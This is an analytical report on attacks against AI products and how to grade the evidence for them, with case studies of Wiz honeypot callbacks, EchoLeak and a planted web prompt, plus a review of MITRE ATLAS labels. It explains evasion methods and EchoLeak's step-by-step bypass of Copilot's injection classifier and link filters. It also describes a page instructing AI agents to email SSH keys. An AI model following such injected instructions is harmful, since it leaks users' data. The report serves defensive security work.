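# Which attacks adversaries actually use against AI products, and how far the evidence reaches

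## Attacks on AI products and the kinds of evidence about them

An AI product is a working system made up of a machine-learning model and the software, accounts, data and tools connected to it. People attack such products for the reasons they attack other software (money, data, free use of someone else's computers), and for a few reasons specific to AI, such as copying a model or getting it to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of an attack from an international security standard. The definition covers any attempt to damage, expose or steal an asset, or to access or use it without permission, so it includes attacks on the rest of the product as well as the model.

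Security teams learn what attackers do through threat intelligence. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes this as collecting, analysing and sharing information about threats so that organisations can anticipate and respond to them. It draws on real activity rather than laboratory tests, but for AI there is far more research on attacks than documentation of real ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024, while Pustozerova and colleagues find relatively few documented incidents in operation.

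### The layers of a product

In this report, an "agent" is a program that sends text to a language model, carries out whatever action the model's output specifies, adds the result to the text, and repeats until the job is done. For example, when a customer asks an online shop's support agent about a late parcel, the agent looks up the order, opens the courier's web page and, if the shop's rules allow it, issues a refund.

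| Layer | In the support agent | What an attacker might do there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that writes replies and requests tools | Query it at scale to train a copy |
| Prompt and retrieved content | The shop's standing instructions, the customer's message, help articles, the courier's page | Plant instructions in a page the agent will open |
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds, email | Steer a refund to the wrong account |
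| Serving software | The servers and gateways that carry requests to the model | Exploit an ordinary software flaw |
| Accounts and keys | The cloud login, and the secret key that pays for model use | Steal the key and run models at the shop's expense |
| Third-party components | Packages, model files and add-ons that outsiders wrote | Publish a malicious update |

Much of this table would be familiar to a security engineer with no knowledge of machine learning. SecurityBrief US reported on one intrusion that Google described in September 2026. The attacker entered a company's cloud through an exposed access token for GitHub, the code-hosting service, then switched on the company's AI services, installed tools for reaching models and requested larger quotas of graphics hardware. None of these steps required a model to misbehave. In the same report, Google linked the fast adoption of AI coding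 tools to several large supply-chain compromises in 2025 and early 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave out attacks of this sort. Their taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and they assign the rest to conventional cybersecurity. That scope is sensible for a taxonomy, but a tester who treated the taxonomy as a full list of threats to the support agent would miss the stolen key.

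Flaws also arise between layers. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on deployed systems with millions of users, developed with full access to those systems. The weakness was often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models processed data they were never meant to handle. Making each model more accurate did not fix this.

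### Attacks on AI, and misuse of AI

An attack on AI targets the AI product itself, whereas misuse employs AI as a tool against somebody else. Having a chatbot draft phishing emails is misuse, while stealing the shop's key is an attack. Some crimes require the criminal to defeat a product's protections first, for instance by manipulating a model into writing malware it would normally refuse to write. Getting past the refusal counts as an attack on the product, but any later use of the malware does not.

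Published "AI threat reports" mostly mix attacks on AI products with attackers' use of AI. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the copying of models alongside attackers' use of AI for reconnaissance, social engineering and malware. In May, Google summarised a pro-Russian influence campaign and a criminal group's supply-chain attacks on AI software in the same list. The September edition is described as "adversarial misuse of AI", although the token theft above was an attack on a victim's AI services. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also combines the two in its September report. *AI in the Crosshairs* (Maier, 2026) lists seven areas of harm in that report, from scams to biological misuse, and only the illicit copying of models is plainly an attack on an AI product.

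Google (2026) stated that it had seen no advanced persistent threats (well-resourced, usually state-linked groups) directly attack frontier models or generative AI products. It had, however, often seen private companies try to copy its models. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online tracker, had 289 entries by 17 November 2026, but it covers attacks in which the attacker used AI as a tool, so the total does not measure how often anyone attacks AI.

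### The four academic families

Adversarial machine learning, the academic study of attacks on models, covers four main families of attack: evasion, poisoning, model extraction and the inference of training data. Researchers also sort attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs.

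Evasion means changing an input so that the model misjudges it. Write the input as a list of numbers x (the brightness of each pixel, say), the model as f, the correct output as y, and the attacker's alteration as A. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the usual condition for success:

‖A(x) − x‖ₚ ≤ ε  and  f(A(x)) ≠ y

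The first part limits how far the altered input can be from the original. The bars stand for that distance, and p determines how it is measured. With p = 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance, and with p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single number. Epsilon (ε) is the maximum distance allowed, which researchers often set so low that a person would not notice the change. The second part requires the output to be wrong.

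To find such an alteration, the classic methods compute gradients. Training a model means reducing its loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct one. A gradient is a list of derivatives of the loss, and training uses the derivatives with respect to the model's own weights. The attacker holds the weights still and differentiates with respect to the input instead, which gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that makes the model more wrong. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, moves each number by ε in that direction:

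A(x) = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Tiny changes to many inputs work because their effects add up. Suppose a model sums 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.5. Changing every input by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the total by 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5. Stronger methods repeat this step many times, bringing the input back within the allowed amount of change after each one.

Computing exact gradients requires the model's weights. A black-box attacker can estimate them by making small changes to the input and observing how the model's confidence score changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, compute gradients on it, and try the resulting attack on the real target. Such attacks often transfer poorly. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which success fell from 100% with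 full access to 33% or lower with realistic, imperfect knowledge. Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so for text, researchers use gradients or plain trial and error to search for strings of characters that make a language model more likely to comply.

Poisoning attacks corrupt the data that a model is trained on or retrieves. In training-data poisoning, an attacker might add images that carry a small patch and a false label, so that the model learns to give that label to any image with the patch. Some large training sets are exposed because they consist of lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and change what they serve. Poisoning retrieved data does not change the model's weights, but one crafted document among the shop's help articles could be enough to change the support agent's answers to questions the attacker chooses.

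In model extraction, an attacker queries a model at scale and trains an imitation of it. AI companies usually call this distillation when the imitation learns from the original's answers. A good copy has commercial value and also gives the attacker a model on which to compute gradients.

Attackers can infer what was in a model's training data because training lowers the model's loss on those records. A record with unusually low loss was therefore probably one of them. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, knowing that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Generative models can also reproduce memorised text, including email addresses and phone numbers.

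### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, which introduced a weakness that attackers can exploit without mathematics. The support agent receives the shop's rules, the customer's message and the courier's web page all as text, and nothing reliably marks the page as information rather than instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command.

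Prompt injection is text that exploits this to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it, and indirect when it is in content the model reads. In the indirect case, the customer is often the victim. For example, someone who can edit the courier's page could add a line telling support agents to email out the customer's order history, and the agent has both the history and an email tool. Because each result becomes part of the next input, the harm may surface many steps after the agent reads the planted text. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want investigators to record an agent's whole trajectory, including its tool calls and what it wrote to memory.

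A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for example by asking it to play a role or demanding that it begin its answer with agreement. Others disguise the request in an encoding or a less common language that the model understands but its safety training did not cover. People write jailbreaks by hand, and researchers also automate the process, using one model to propose attempts, a second as the target and a third to judge the results.

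### Six kinds of record

Evidence that anyone does these things outside a laboratory comes from six kinds of record:

- Incident repositories are public catalogues. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques and cases, and the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database.
- Honeypots are decoy systems that security companies and academics put online to record what attackers do to them.
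- Provider logs belong to the companies that run the models, such as Google and Anthropic, which publish selected findings.
- Web crawls come from search companies and security researchers who scan pages for text aimed at AI agents.
- Forensic reports on compromised components come from security firms and software maintainers who take apart a malicious package, model file or add-on.
- Operators of detection systems, such as spam filters, phishing detectors and identity checks, see what people submit to get past them.

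Even a clear result from one of these can leave the attacker unidentified. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a unique web address and decoy credentials. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, reports that third parties opened the addresses and used the cloud credentials, so somebody had access to the prompts. Dragos points to compromised providers, marketplace operators reading customers' prompts without authorisation, and careless data handling, which are different problems for a buyer of AI services.

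### The dispute

Some security researchers argue that real attackers use simple methods and that most companies can therefore leave academic attacks out of their product testing. Evtimov and colleagues concluded in 2020 that unsophisticated attacks were more probable than adversarial examples, because most relevant attackers cannot make tiny changes to a model's input and have no reason to limit themselves to such changes. They added that the crude attacks were just as hard to defend against, a point that people who cite the finding for reassurance tend to omit. Their evidence came from their own team's attempts to break the systems, not from records of real intrusions. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2023 study with "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" in its title, write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise.

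Raff and colleagues calculate when it is worthwhile to harden a model against evasion, which usually reduces its accuracy. If all errors are equally harmful and hardening stops every attack, it breaks even when the accuracy lost equals the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of its inputs that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, hardening is worthwhile only if it reduces accuracy by less than 0.95 of a percentage point. They also reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases and found that most lacked a malicious attacker, a plausible motive or a complete system.

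The arithmetic is sound, but the result is very sensitive to its inputs. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, as it might for loan fraud, the same equation makes a loss of about 48 points acceptable. Nobody can determine p from the public record. The case review is narrower than it looks, because it excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone. It also said that stealing a model made little sense when a rival could build its own, but by February 2026 Google was reporting frequent attempts by companies all over the world.

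Others answer that too few attacks are on record to show what attackers avoid. Krawczyk and colleagues note that many attacks go unreported or come to light only after deployment, and the security company Zenity complains that researchers in this area are observing their own activity. Gaps are also likely because a successful alteration too small for people to notice will look like an ordinary mistake by the model, whereas use of a stolen key shows up as charges on a bill. The gaps are wider for agents because no standard exists for reporting security incidents that involve them.

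People who agree about the facts could still disagree about what to test. Pustozerova and colleagues accept that attackers have not yet used optimised attacks on a large scale, but still want companies to prepare for them because the damage could be high and an agent's autonomy may increase it.

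## How to grade a report of an attack

It is better to grade each claim in a report than the report as a whole, because one report often contains claims of very different quality. A company may have firm evidence that someone broke into a server but weak evidence about how they did it. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Agents of Chaos*. They extracted 284 separate attacks on AI agents from 98 papers, advisories and incident reports, and recorded what access each attacker needed, what setting the evidence came from and how strong the evidence was. They warn that their counts reflect what people have written about, not how often attacks happen.

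Readers can grade most claims about an attack by asking who acted, how far the attack got, what evidence the reporter captured, and who is reporting. The grade applies to one claim about one event, whereas the maturity labels in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue apply to a technique as a whole.

### Four questions about the event

An adversary wants something at the victim's expense, but other people also write text that fits the definition of prompt injection. Researchers probe products over the public internet, often with the same tools as criminals. Pranksters hide jokes in web pages. Site owners address instructions to language models to keep AI crawlers away or to get a better write-up in an AI summary. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) describes a growing tension between sites and the automated systems that read them. The best sign of an adversary is an act that a tester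 would have no reason to do, such as spending on a stolen account or installing a cryptocurrency miner. Without such a sign, it is fine to grade the writer's intent as "unknown".

How far the attack got has four levels:

- Vulnerability found: someone showed that a flaw exists, perhaps with a complete working demonstration, but only on systems they were entitled to test.
- Attempt seen: someone aimed the attack at other people's products.
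- Attempt succeeded: the model followed the instruction, the command ran, or the filter let the input through.
- Harm done: somebody lost data, money or service.

Headlines don't clearly separate these levels. "Exploit" can mean code that works in a demonstration, and "real-world" can mean that the product was real even though there was no real attacker. A honeypot can rarely show more than a successful attempt, because a decoy has no customers to harm. Legal reporting is biased the other way, toward attacks that cause harm. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents depends on harm, so it doesn't cover a compromised agent that causes no such harm.

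A reporter may have captured the payload (the input the attacker sent), its effects, both, or neither. If neither was captured, the claim is an inference. The best reports include both, because a payload alone doesn't show whether the attack worked, and effects alone don't show what caused them. Payloads are especially easy to lose with agents. Pustozerova and colleagues note that manipulated text may exist in an agent's context only briefly, before or during the run, so they want operators to store the whole context in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

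The last question is who reports the attack and what they sell. Security companies own many of the sensors, so ignoring vendors would discard much of the evidence. It is more useful to check whether the weakest part of the claim is also the part that helps sales. Secondhand reports can also overstate the original. In April 2026, Google published a scan of the public web that found instructions to AI systems in the text of pages. AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", although Google had not reported any hijacked agents.

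Careful readers will still disagree about some grades. In Truong-Le and colleagues' study, two people independently judged whether each source contained evidence for an attack. They agreed on 89% of the sources, but one answer was so common that they would have agreed on about 84% by chance. When a claim will decide how a company spends its testing budget, it is worth having a second person grade the report.

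### Four tests of resemblance

The slogan that real attackers don't compute gradients is only about method. An attack can use a different method from laboratory work and still have the same goal, so it helps to compare real attacks with laboratory work in four separate ways.

The first test is whether the attacker's goal matches the aim of one of the four academic families of attack. Stealing a company's documents through its assistant does not, and neither does using the company's servers to mine cryptocurrency. Academics also study prompt injection, but the tests use the four older families because the dispute about real attackers is mostly about those.

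Access is harder to match than the terms white-box and black-box suggest. An attacker who plants text on a web page may never learn which agents read it, and so may have less than black-box access. An administrator's stolen login lets an attacker control the product without knowing anything about the model.

The main distinction in method is between automated optimisation and manual trial and error. Optimisation means a loop that scores each attempt and uses the score to choose the next one. Sending the same message to 10,000 servers is automated, but it isn't optimisation. A single captured payload rarely shows which method was used. A string of odd characters suggests optimisation, but optimisation run by a language model can produce fluent sentences that look human-written. Showing that optimisation took place usually requires the sequence of attempts.

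The fourth test is whether the attacker in the report worked under the same constraints as a real attacker. Much evasion research allows only changes smaller than ε, as in the earlier formula. Real attackers have different constraints. An email, for example, has to look normal to the employee who opens it but can be any length.

The four answers have different consequences for a tester, so it would be a mistake to add them up into a score. If the method matches, academic attack software is a realistic test. If only the goal matches, the company should still test for that failure, but people trying attacks by hand may imitate the attacker better.

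### Callbacks without a prompt

*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoy AI servers run by Wiz, a cloud security company. One of its three main findings is what Wiz calls "blind prompt injection", in which an attacker who can't see an agent's output tells the agent to run a command that looks up an internet name the attacker controls. If the lookup arrives, the attacker knows the command ran. Wiz reported this on decoys of LangChain and Flowise (two frameworks for building agents), OpenWebUI (a chat interface) and Node-RED (a visual tool for connecting devices and online services). After the lookup confirmed that commands ran, the attackers fetched more code from a text-sharing site, and successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner.

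Wiz then states that it does not have the natural-language prompt. It printed a reconstruction, clearly labelled as one, based on publicly known injection techniques. Wiz recorded callbacks, commands and the tree of processes that ran them. The claim that an attacker prompted a language model to run the commands is an inference.

Ordinary remote code execution, the obvious alternative, would leave nearly the same trace. It lets an outsider run commands directly through a software flaw or an open control panel. PortSwigger, which makes software for testing websites, teaches the same kind of lookup as a check for blind command injection, a flaw that needs no language model. Attackers also use callbacks to look for other flaws. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports blind callback probes against decoys of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, to test whether the server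 could be made to send web requests.

An attacker who finds an open Node-RED editor can run system commands without having to manipulate a model. Node-RED's security guide warns that by default anyone who can reach the editor can open it and deploy changes. Those changes can include adding a built-in component that runs system commands, which FlowFuse documents. Criminals have done much the same before. *September 18*, a warning Paul posted on an energy-monitoring forum, describes malware that got in through Node-RED and installed cryptocurrency miners.

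Two smaller details also fit the ordinary explanation. Toradex's documentation shows that Node-RED's standard container starts in the folder above the miner's, so the miner may simply have landed near where the attacker's commands were running, although Wiz suggests that the attackers chose the folder as camouflage. The second detail is an encoded command in Wiz's report, which prints a short marker, changes the permissions on a file, and prints a second marker, with any error messages sent to the same output. Markers like these help a program find the result of its command in a longer response, so they are of little use to a "blind" attacker, meaning one who can't see the output.

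The general rule for weighing such a trace is Bayes's:

odds after = odds before × P(trace | prompt injection) / P(trace | ordinary code execution)

If both routes would produce the callback and the miner about equally often, the fraction is close to 1 and the trace doesn't help tell them apart. Someone who thought ordinary code execution was four times as likely as the other route on an exposed Node-RED server should still think so after reading about the callbacks. The markers lower the fraction to somewhat below 1.

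Wiz's reading could be right, since some LangChain and Flowise agents have tools that run system commands, and Wiz may hold evidence that it did not publish. But on another decoy in the same study, Wiz recorded the full text of a chat message in which an attacker asked a model to name itself. A prompt sent directly to an exposed agent would normally arrive in a similar request, so its absence needs an explanation. The process tree doesn't help much, because the agent software would usually be the parent of the command in both cases. The text of the request, or a log showing the model calling a command tool with those arguments, would settle the question. It would also help to know whether the decoys had a working model with such a tool, which Wiz does not say.

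The miner makes it very likely that an adversary was involved, and the commands did run, although only on decoys. Wiz sells a sensor that detects this sort of process, and the finding would support that product whether or not prompt injection was involved. The uncertain part is the prompt injection label, which also makes the finding sound new. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) repeated the label without mentioning that the prompt is missing. On resemblance, mining cryptocurrency is not an academic goal, and nobody can grade the other three tests without the payload.

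### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI tools, found it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how a single email from a stranger could extract confidential data:

1. The email contained instructions to Copilot, worded as a normal business request to the human recipient. That got it past the classifier that Microsoft used to detect prompt injection.
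2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and followed the instructions in it.
3. Copilot put confidential details into the address of a link in its answer. Microsoft's filter removed external links written in the usual format but missed a less common one.
4. The attacker had Copilot present the link as an image, which the employee's browser would try to load without a click.
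5. The browser was set to load images only from approved sites. A Microsoft Teams preview service was on the approved list and would fetch any address given to it, so it passed the request, with the data inside, to the attacker's server.

Only the first two steps depend on fooling a model. The rest are ordinary web security failures, and fixing any one of them would have stopped this version from leaking data automatically.

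Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their paper's title, but they write that there was no evidence of exploitation in the wild. EchoLeak was "real-world" in the sense that it affected a real product. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, published it on 11 June, and said that nobody had exploited it. More than a year later, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still reports no known exploitation against customers.

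The official record contains several numbers that could be mistaken for evidence of attacks. In the copy at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, Microsoft rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US national database rates it at 7.5. Both figures estimate how bad exploitation would be. The copy also includes a November 2026 forecast of about a 7% chance of exploitation, higher than for 94% of vulnerabilities, although the flaw had been closed for 18 months. The relevant field is exploitation, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none".

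Even that entry may be inaccurate. *Gathering Information About Exploitation*, published by CERT/CC, which maintains the scheme, defines "none" as no evidence of active exploitation and no public demonstration of how to do it. CISA dated its decision 14 June 2025, three days after Aim had publicly described the attack, so "public proof of concept" would arguably have been more accurate. The GCVE copy shows no later decision.

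Few people could have noticed an attack. The email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image. A customer's network log would have shown a request to a Microsoft address. Microsoft was best placed to detect an attack, but it also had a commercial reason to give a reassuring answer. An attack is even harder to detect when the data leaves from the provider's side. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, where the request came from the service itself and might not appear in the victim's logs. EchoLeak should therefore be recorded as "no exploitation reported", which is a weaker claim than "never exploited".

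EchoLeak partly passes the test of goal. Getting a malicious email past a classifier is evasion, but the final aim was to steal documents. In Reddy and Gujral's account, the attacker could only send content to the organisation and could not query the victim's Copilot, which is less access than academic black-box attacks assume. They describe an attack chain that people worked out one safeguard at a time, without automated search. The email had to look like ordinary business, but it did not have to stay close to an original.

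### A data-theft prompt on a public page

Google's web scan found a small number of hidden instructions meant to steal data. Google showed one as an example and judged that the site's author was running an experiment. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, the text was an instruction for any AI reading the page to email the computer's list of user accounts, the contents of the user's SSH key folder, and the machine's network address.

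Google's evidence is the reverse of Wiz's, since it includes the payload but no effects. A web archive preserves what a page contained, but cannot show whether an agent read or obeyed it. Google therefore saw at most an attempt, and if whoever wrote the page was experimenting, it was not an attack in the wild, even though the page was public.

Google's view of the author's intent is also an inference, and the request itself is ambiguous. It asks for the list of accounts, which testers traditionally request to prove that they can read files, and which doesn't normally contain passwords on modern systems. But it also asks for login keys, which are worth stealing. If a user's agent complied, the keys would go to a stranger whatever the author intended. Whether the author was an attacker or a tester matters when counting adversaries, but a company can test whether its own agent would comply without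 knowing the author's intent.

Google develops the Gemini models and has an interest in people trusting agents that browse the web. Its finding of little sophistication suits that interest, though it also reported that malicious examples were increasing. The prompt has little in common with the academic attacks. Its goal was to steal files, its author could only publish a page and wait, and its plain request for files shows no sign of optimisation or of any limit on its wording.

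### Grading table

The table applies the scheme to all three cases. Where the evidence can't support an answer, the entry is "unknown".

| Question or test | Possible answers | Wiz's callbacks | EchoLeak | Prompt in Google's scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Adversary, researcher, prankster, site owner, unknown | Adversary | Researchers | Site author, probably experimenting |
| How far did it get? | Vulnerability found, attempt seen, attempt succeeded, harm done | Attempt succeeded, on decoys | Vulnerability found; no exploitation reported | Attempt seen, at most |
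| What did the reporter capture? | Payload, effects, inference | Effects; prompt injection is an inference | Payload and effects, in a demonstration | Payload |
| What does the reporter sell? | Name the product | Cloud security tools | Aim: AI security; Microsoft: Copilot | Gemini |
| Same goal? | Yes, partly, no, unknown | No | Partly | No |
| Same access? | Yes, partly, no, unknown | Unknown | No | No |
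| Same method? | Yes, partly, no, unknown | Unknown | No | Probably not |
| Same constraints? | Yes, partly, no, unknown | Unknown | No | No |

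## Counting cases in incident repositories

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, labels every technique by the evidence behind it and every case as an incident or an exercise. These labels cover only what has been entered in the catalogue, and the totals depend heavily on who writes entries and why, so they are not a reliable count of real attacks.

### How ATLAS is organised

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue takes its layout from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and some techniques have subtypes. A case study describes one event and the techniques used in it. The July release of the catalogue's data file, *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 subtypes and 37 mitigations (recommended defences).

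Between 25 and 30 December 2022, the Python Package Index hosted a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. The standard installer fetched the malicious package instead of the real component, which exposed sensitive information from the affected machines. ATLAS lists the tactic as initial access and the technique as supply-chain compromise, with AI software as the subtype. It labels the case study an "Incident" and lists the actor as unknown.

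Much of the material comes from volunteers. MITRE (2026) describes a move to monthly releases and new forms that make it easier for outsiders to propose techniques, mitigations and case studies. Participating companies include Siemens, Standard Chartered and Verizon Business.

### Maturity labels

In autumn 2025, MITRE added a maturity label to each technique and subtype. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. There are three levels:

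- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a demonstration, or an exercise by hired or in-house testers, on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident involving an AI system.

The following figures come from a hand count of the maturity field in the July 2026 file, with each technique and each subtype counted once.

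| Label | Techniques | Subtypes | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realized | 45 | 23 | 68 (38%) |
| Demonstrated | 51 | 41 | 92 (52%) |
| Feasible | 5 | 13 | 18 (10%) |
| Total | 101 | 77 | 178 |

The 38% is the share of entries labeled Realized, not the share of attacks on AI that are real. One incident is enough to make a technique Realized, and further incidents don't change the label. One incident can also account for several entries. For example, a single malicious tool could have justified five of the 68 Realized entries, because all five describe parts of the same kind of attack, in which someone publishes a poisoned tool for AI agents and a victim installs and uses it.

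Many of the Realized entries are also not specific to AI. MITRE tags each entry with the kinds of system it applies to, and 22 of the 68 are tagged only "Enterprise". These include phishing, stolen accounts and searching a computer for files. They belong in the catalogue because attackers use them against AI products, but they provide little evidence about whether attackers use methods from machine-learning research.

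Growth in MITRE's catalogue is a poor guide to growth in attacks, because some of it comes from reorganising entries. The catalogue grew from 112 entries in autumn 2025 (66 techniques and 46 subtypes) to 178 in the July 2026 file. Eight of those 178 date from 31 July 2026, when MITRE divided tool poisoning into three subtypes and grouped the publication of poisoned datasets, models and tools under one technique.

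### How the academic techniques score

This table shows the labels for the techniques closest to academic research, alongside those for prompt injection, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks.

| Area | Realized | Demonstrated | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Evade AI model; craft adversarial data; manual modification | White-box optimisation; black-box optimisation; black-box transfer; backdoor trigger; create proxy model | Use a ready-made model as a proxy |
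| Poisoning | Training-data poisoning | Poison a model's weights; poison retrieved documents | Poison data that an agent's tools read |
| Copying models and inferring training data | Exfiltration via inference API; extract AI model | Train a proxy by replication | Infer training-data membership; invert a model |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Prompt injection; direct injection; jailbreak | Indirect injection; injection triggered by an event | None |
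| Supply chain | Supply-chain compromise; software; data; models; agent tools | Container registry | Hardware |

The evasion row bears directly on the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. "Craft adversarial data" is Realized, which means MITRE has linked it to real attackers, but the only one of its five subtypes with that rating is manual modification, in which a person changes the input by trial and error. The two kinds of optimisation and transfer from a substitute model are only Demonstrated, which means MITRE has linked them only to researchers and testers.

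The main technique's label alone doesn't show this. In the July file, no technique has a lower label than any of its subtypes, so one Realized subtype seems to be enough for the whole technique to be labeled Realized. "Exfiltration via inference API" is another example. It is labeled Realized and covers three academic attacks, but only one of them, model extraction, is Realized. The other two, inferring whether a record was in the training data and reconstructing the data from a model's confidence scores, are still Feasible.

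Model copying appears twice, as "Extract AI model" and "train a proxy by replication". The two entries describe the same procedure in almost the same words, but for different purposes. Extraction, which is theft, is labelled Realized, while training a proxy to prepare attacks on the original is labelled only Demonstrated. This is consistent with attackers wanting models because they are valuable, and having little use for them as a step towards evasion.

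The Realized label on obtaining ready-made software for adversarial attacks is consistent with that picture, because it is not evidence that criminals have used the research libraries named in the entry. Those three libraries, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox, can compute gradient-based attacks, but the entry also includes tools that nobody designed for attacking AI. The case of the mutated ransomware samples on the file-sharing service VirusTotal would qualify, because someone there used a general program for rewriting code.

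MITRE's catalogue lists indirect prompt injection as only Demonstrated. MITRE has added a filter so that users can prioritise emerging or mature threats. A company that filtered for only Realized techniques when planning its tests would leave out indirect injection, which EchoLeak used, and the poisoning of retrieved documents.

Labels can also understate the evidence in their own entries. MITRE labels deepfake-assisted phishing "Feasible", which should mean that it has worked only in research, but the same entry refers to a reported $25 million loss at the engineering company Arup and an FBI warning about faked voices of senior US officials. This may be because these scams deceive people, whereas "Realized" is meant for attacks on AI systems. It may also be because MITRE bases its labels on its own case studies and has not yet written one about such a scam.

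### Incidents that are not attacks

MITRE also gives each case study a type. Of the 18 lowest-numbered case studies, which cover events from 2016 to January 2023, 12 are exercises and six are incidents. In five of the exercises, a company attacked its own product or model: two at Palo Alto Networks, two at Microsoft and one at Kaspersky. Most products built on language models came after January 2023, so the split between exercises and incidents may differ in newer cases.

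Even a case labeled "Incident" may not involve an adversary. One of the six involves Clearview AI, which sells a face-recognition tool to police forces. Its code repository had a password, but a faulty setting let anyone register an account. A researcher at the security company spiderSilk got in and found production credentials, keys to storage holding 70,000 video samples, and copies of Clearview's applications. ATLAS lists the researchers as the actor. The case study describes what a "bad actor" could have done with the training data but does not report that anyone did it. On the scale used for grading reports, this is a vulnerability that researchers found.

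MathGPT was a public website that used the language model GPT-3 to turn maths questions into Python code, which the site then ran. In January 2023, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp wrote prompts that made the model produce code of his choosing. He obtained the site's secret key for GPT-3 and caused a denial of service, then told the site's developers. ATLAS labels this case an exercise, although its own description includes the words "in this incident". Stumpp arguably did more to a live product than the researcher did to Clearview. ATLAS does not seem to follow a clear rule when choosing between the two labels.

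A third entry would not count as an attack under most definitions. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Researchers at Brown University built their own version from OpenAI's published description and open-source materials. They did not break into anything or query the withheld model. ATLAS includes the episode as an exercise because a malicious group could have done the same.

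Excluding Clearview, five of the 18 cases could be attacks by adversaries. They are the tax fraud that defeated face recognition in Shanghai, the abuse of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the VirusTotal samples, the PyTorch package, and a benefits fraud in which a man wearing wigs passed an identity check with stolen personal details. The actor and motive in the VirusTotal case are unknown. None of the five descriptions mentions an optimised input, whereas in at least three of the 12 exercises, researchers used a model's responses, or a copy of the model, to work out how to change the input. This fits what the sceptics predict, but five cases are too few to support a percentage.

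### Raff and colleagues' review

Raff and colleagues examined alleged real-world cases more strictly in the 2025 conference version of their paper. They began with ATLAS's case studies and dropped any that had no other detailed source or that relied on human effort alone. They then added well-known papers that presented their attacks as practical. This gave them eight cases, five of which are in ATLAS.

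To count as real-world, an event had to happen to an organisation that did not want it, and the attacker had to intend harm. Raff and colleagues list six ways in which a case can fall short:

1. The attacker would have had an easier way to reach the same goal.
2. The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants.
3. The defender could largely prevent it with existing methods from outside machine learning.
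4. It happened in a purely academic setting, with curated data and no complete system.
5. Academics attacked a realistic or live system without malice.
6. An outsider disclosed the flaw and the victim responded, but nobody confirmed malicious use.

| Case | In ATLAS? | Shortcomings |
|---|---|---|
| Strings that made the Cylance antivirus accept malicious files | Yes | 6 |
| Copying a machine-translation service | Yes | 2, 4, 5 |
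| Clearview AI's exposed code and data | Yes | 6 |
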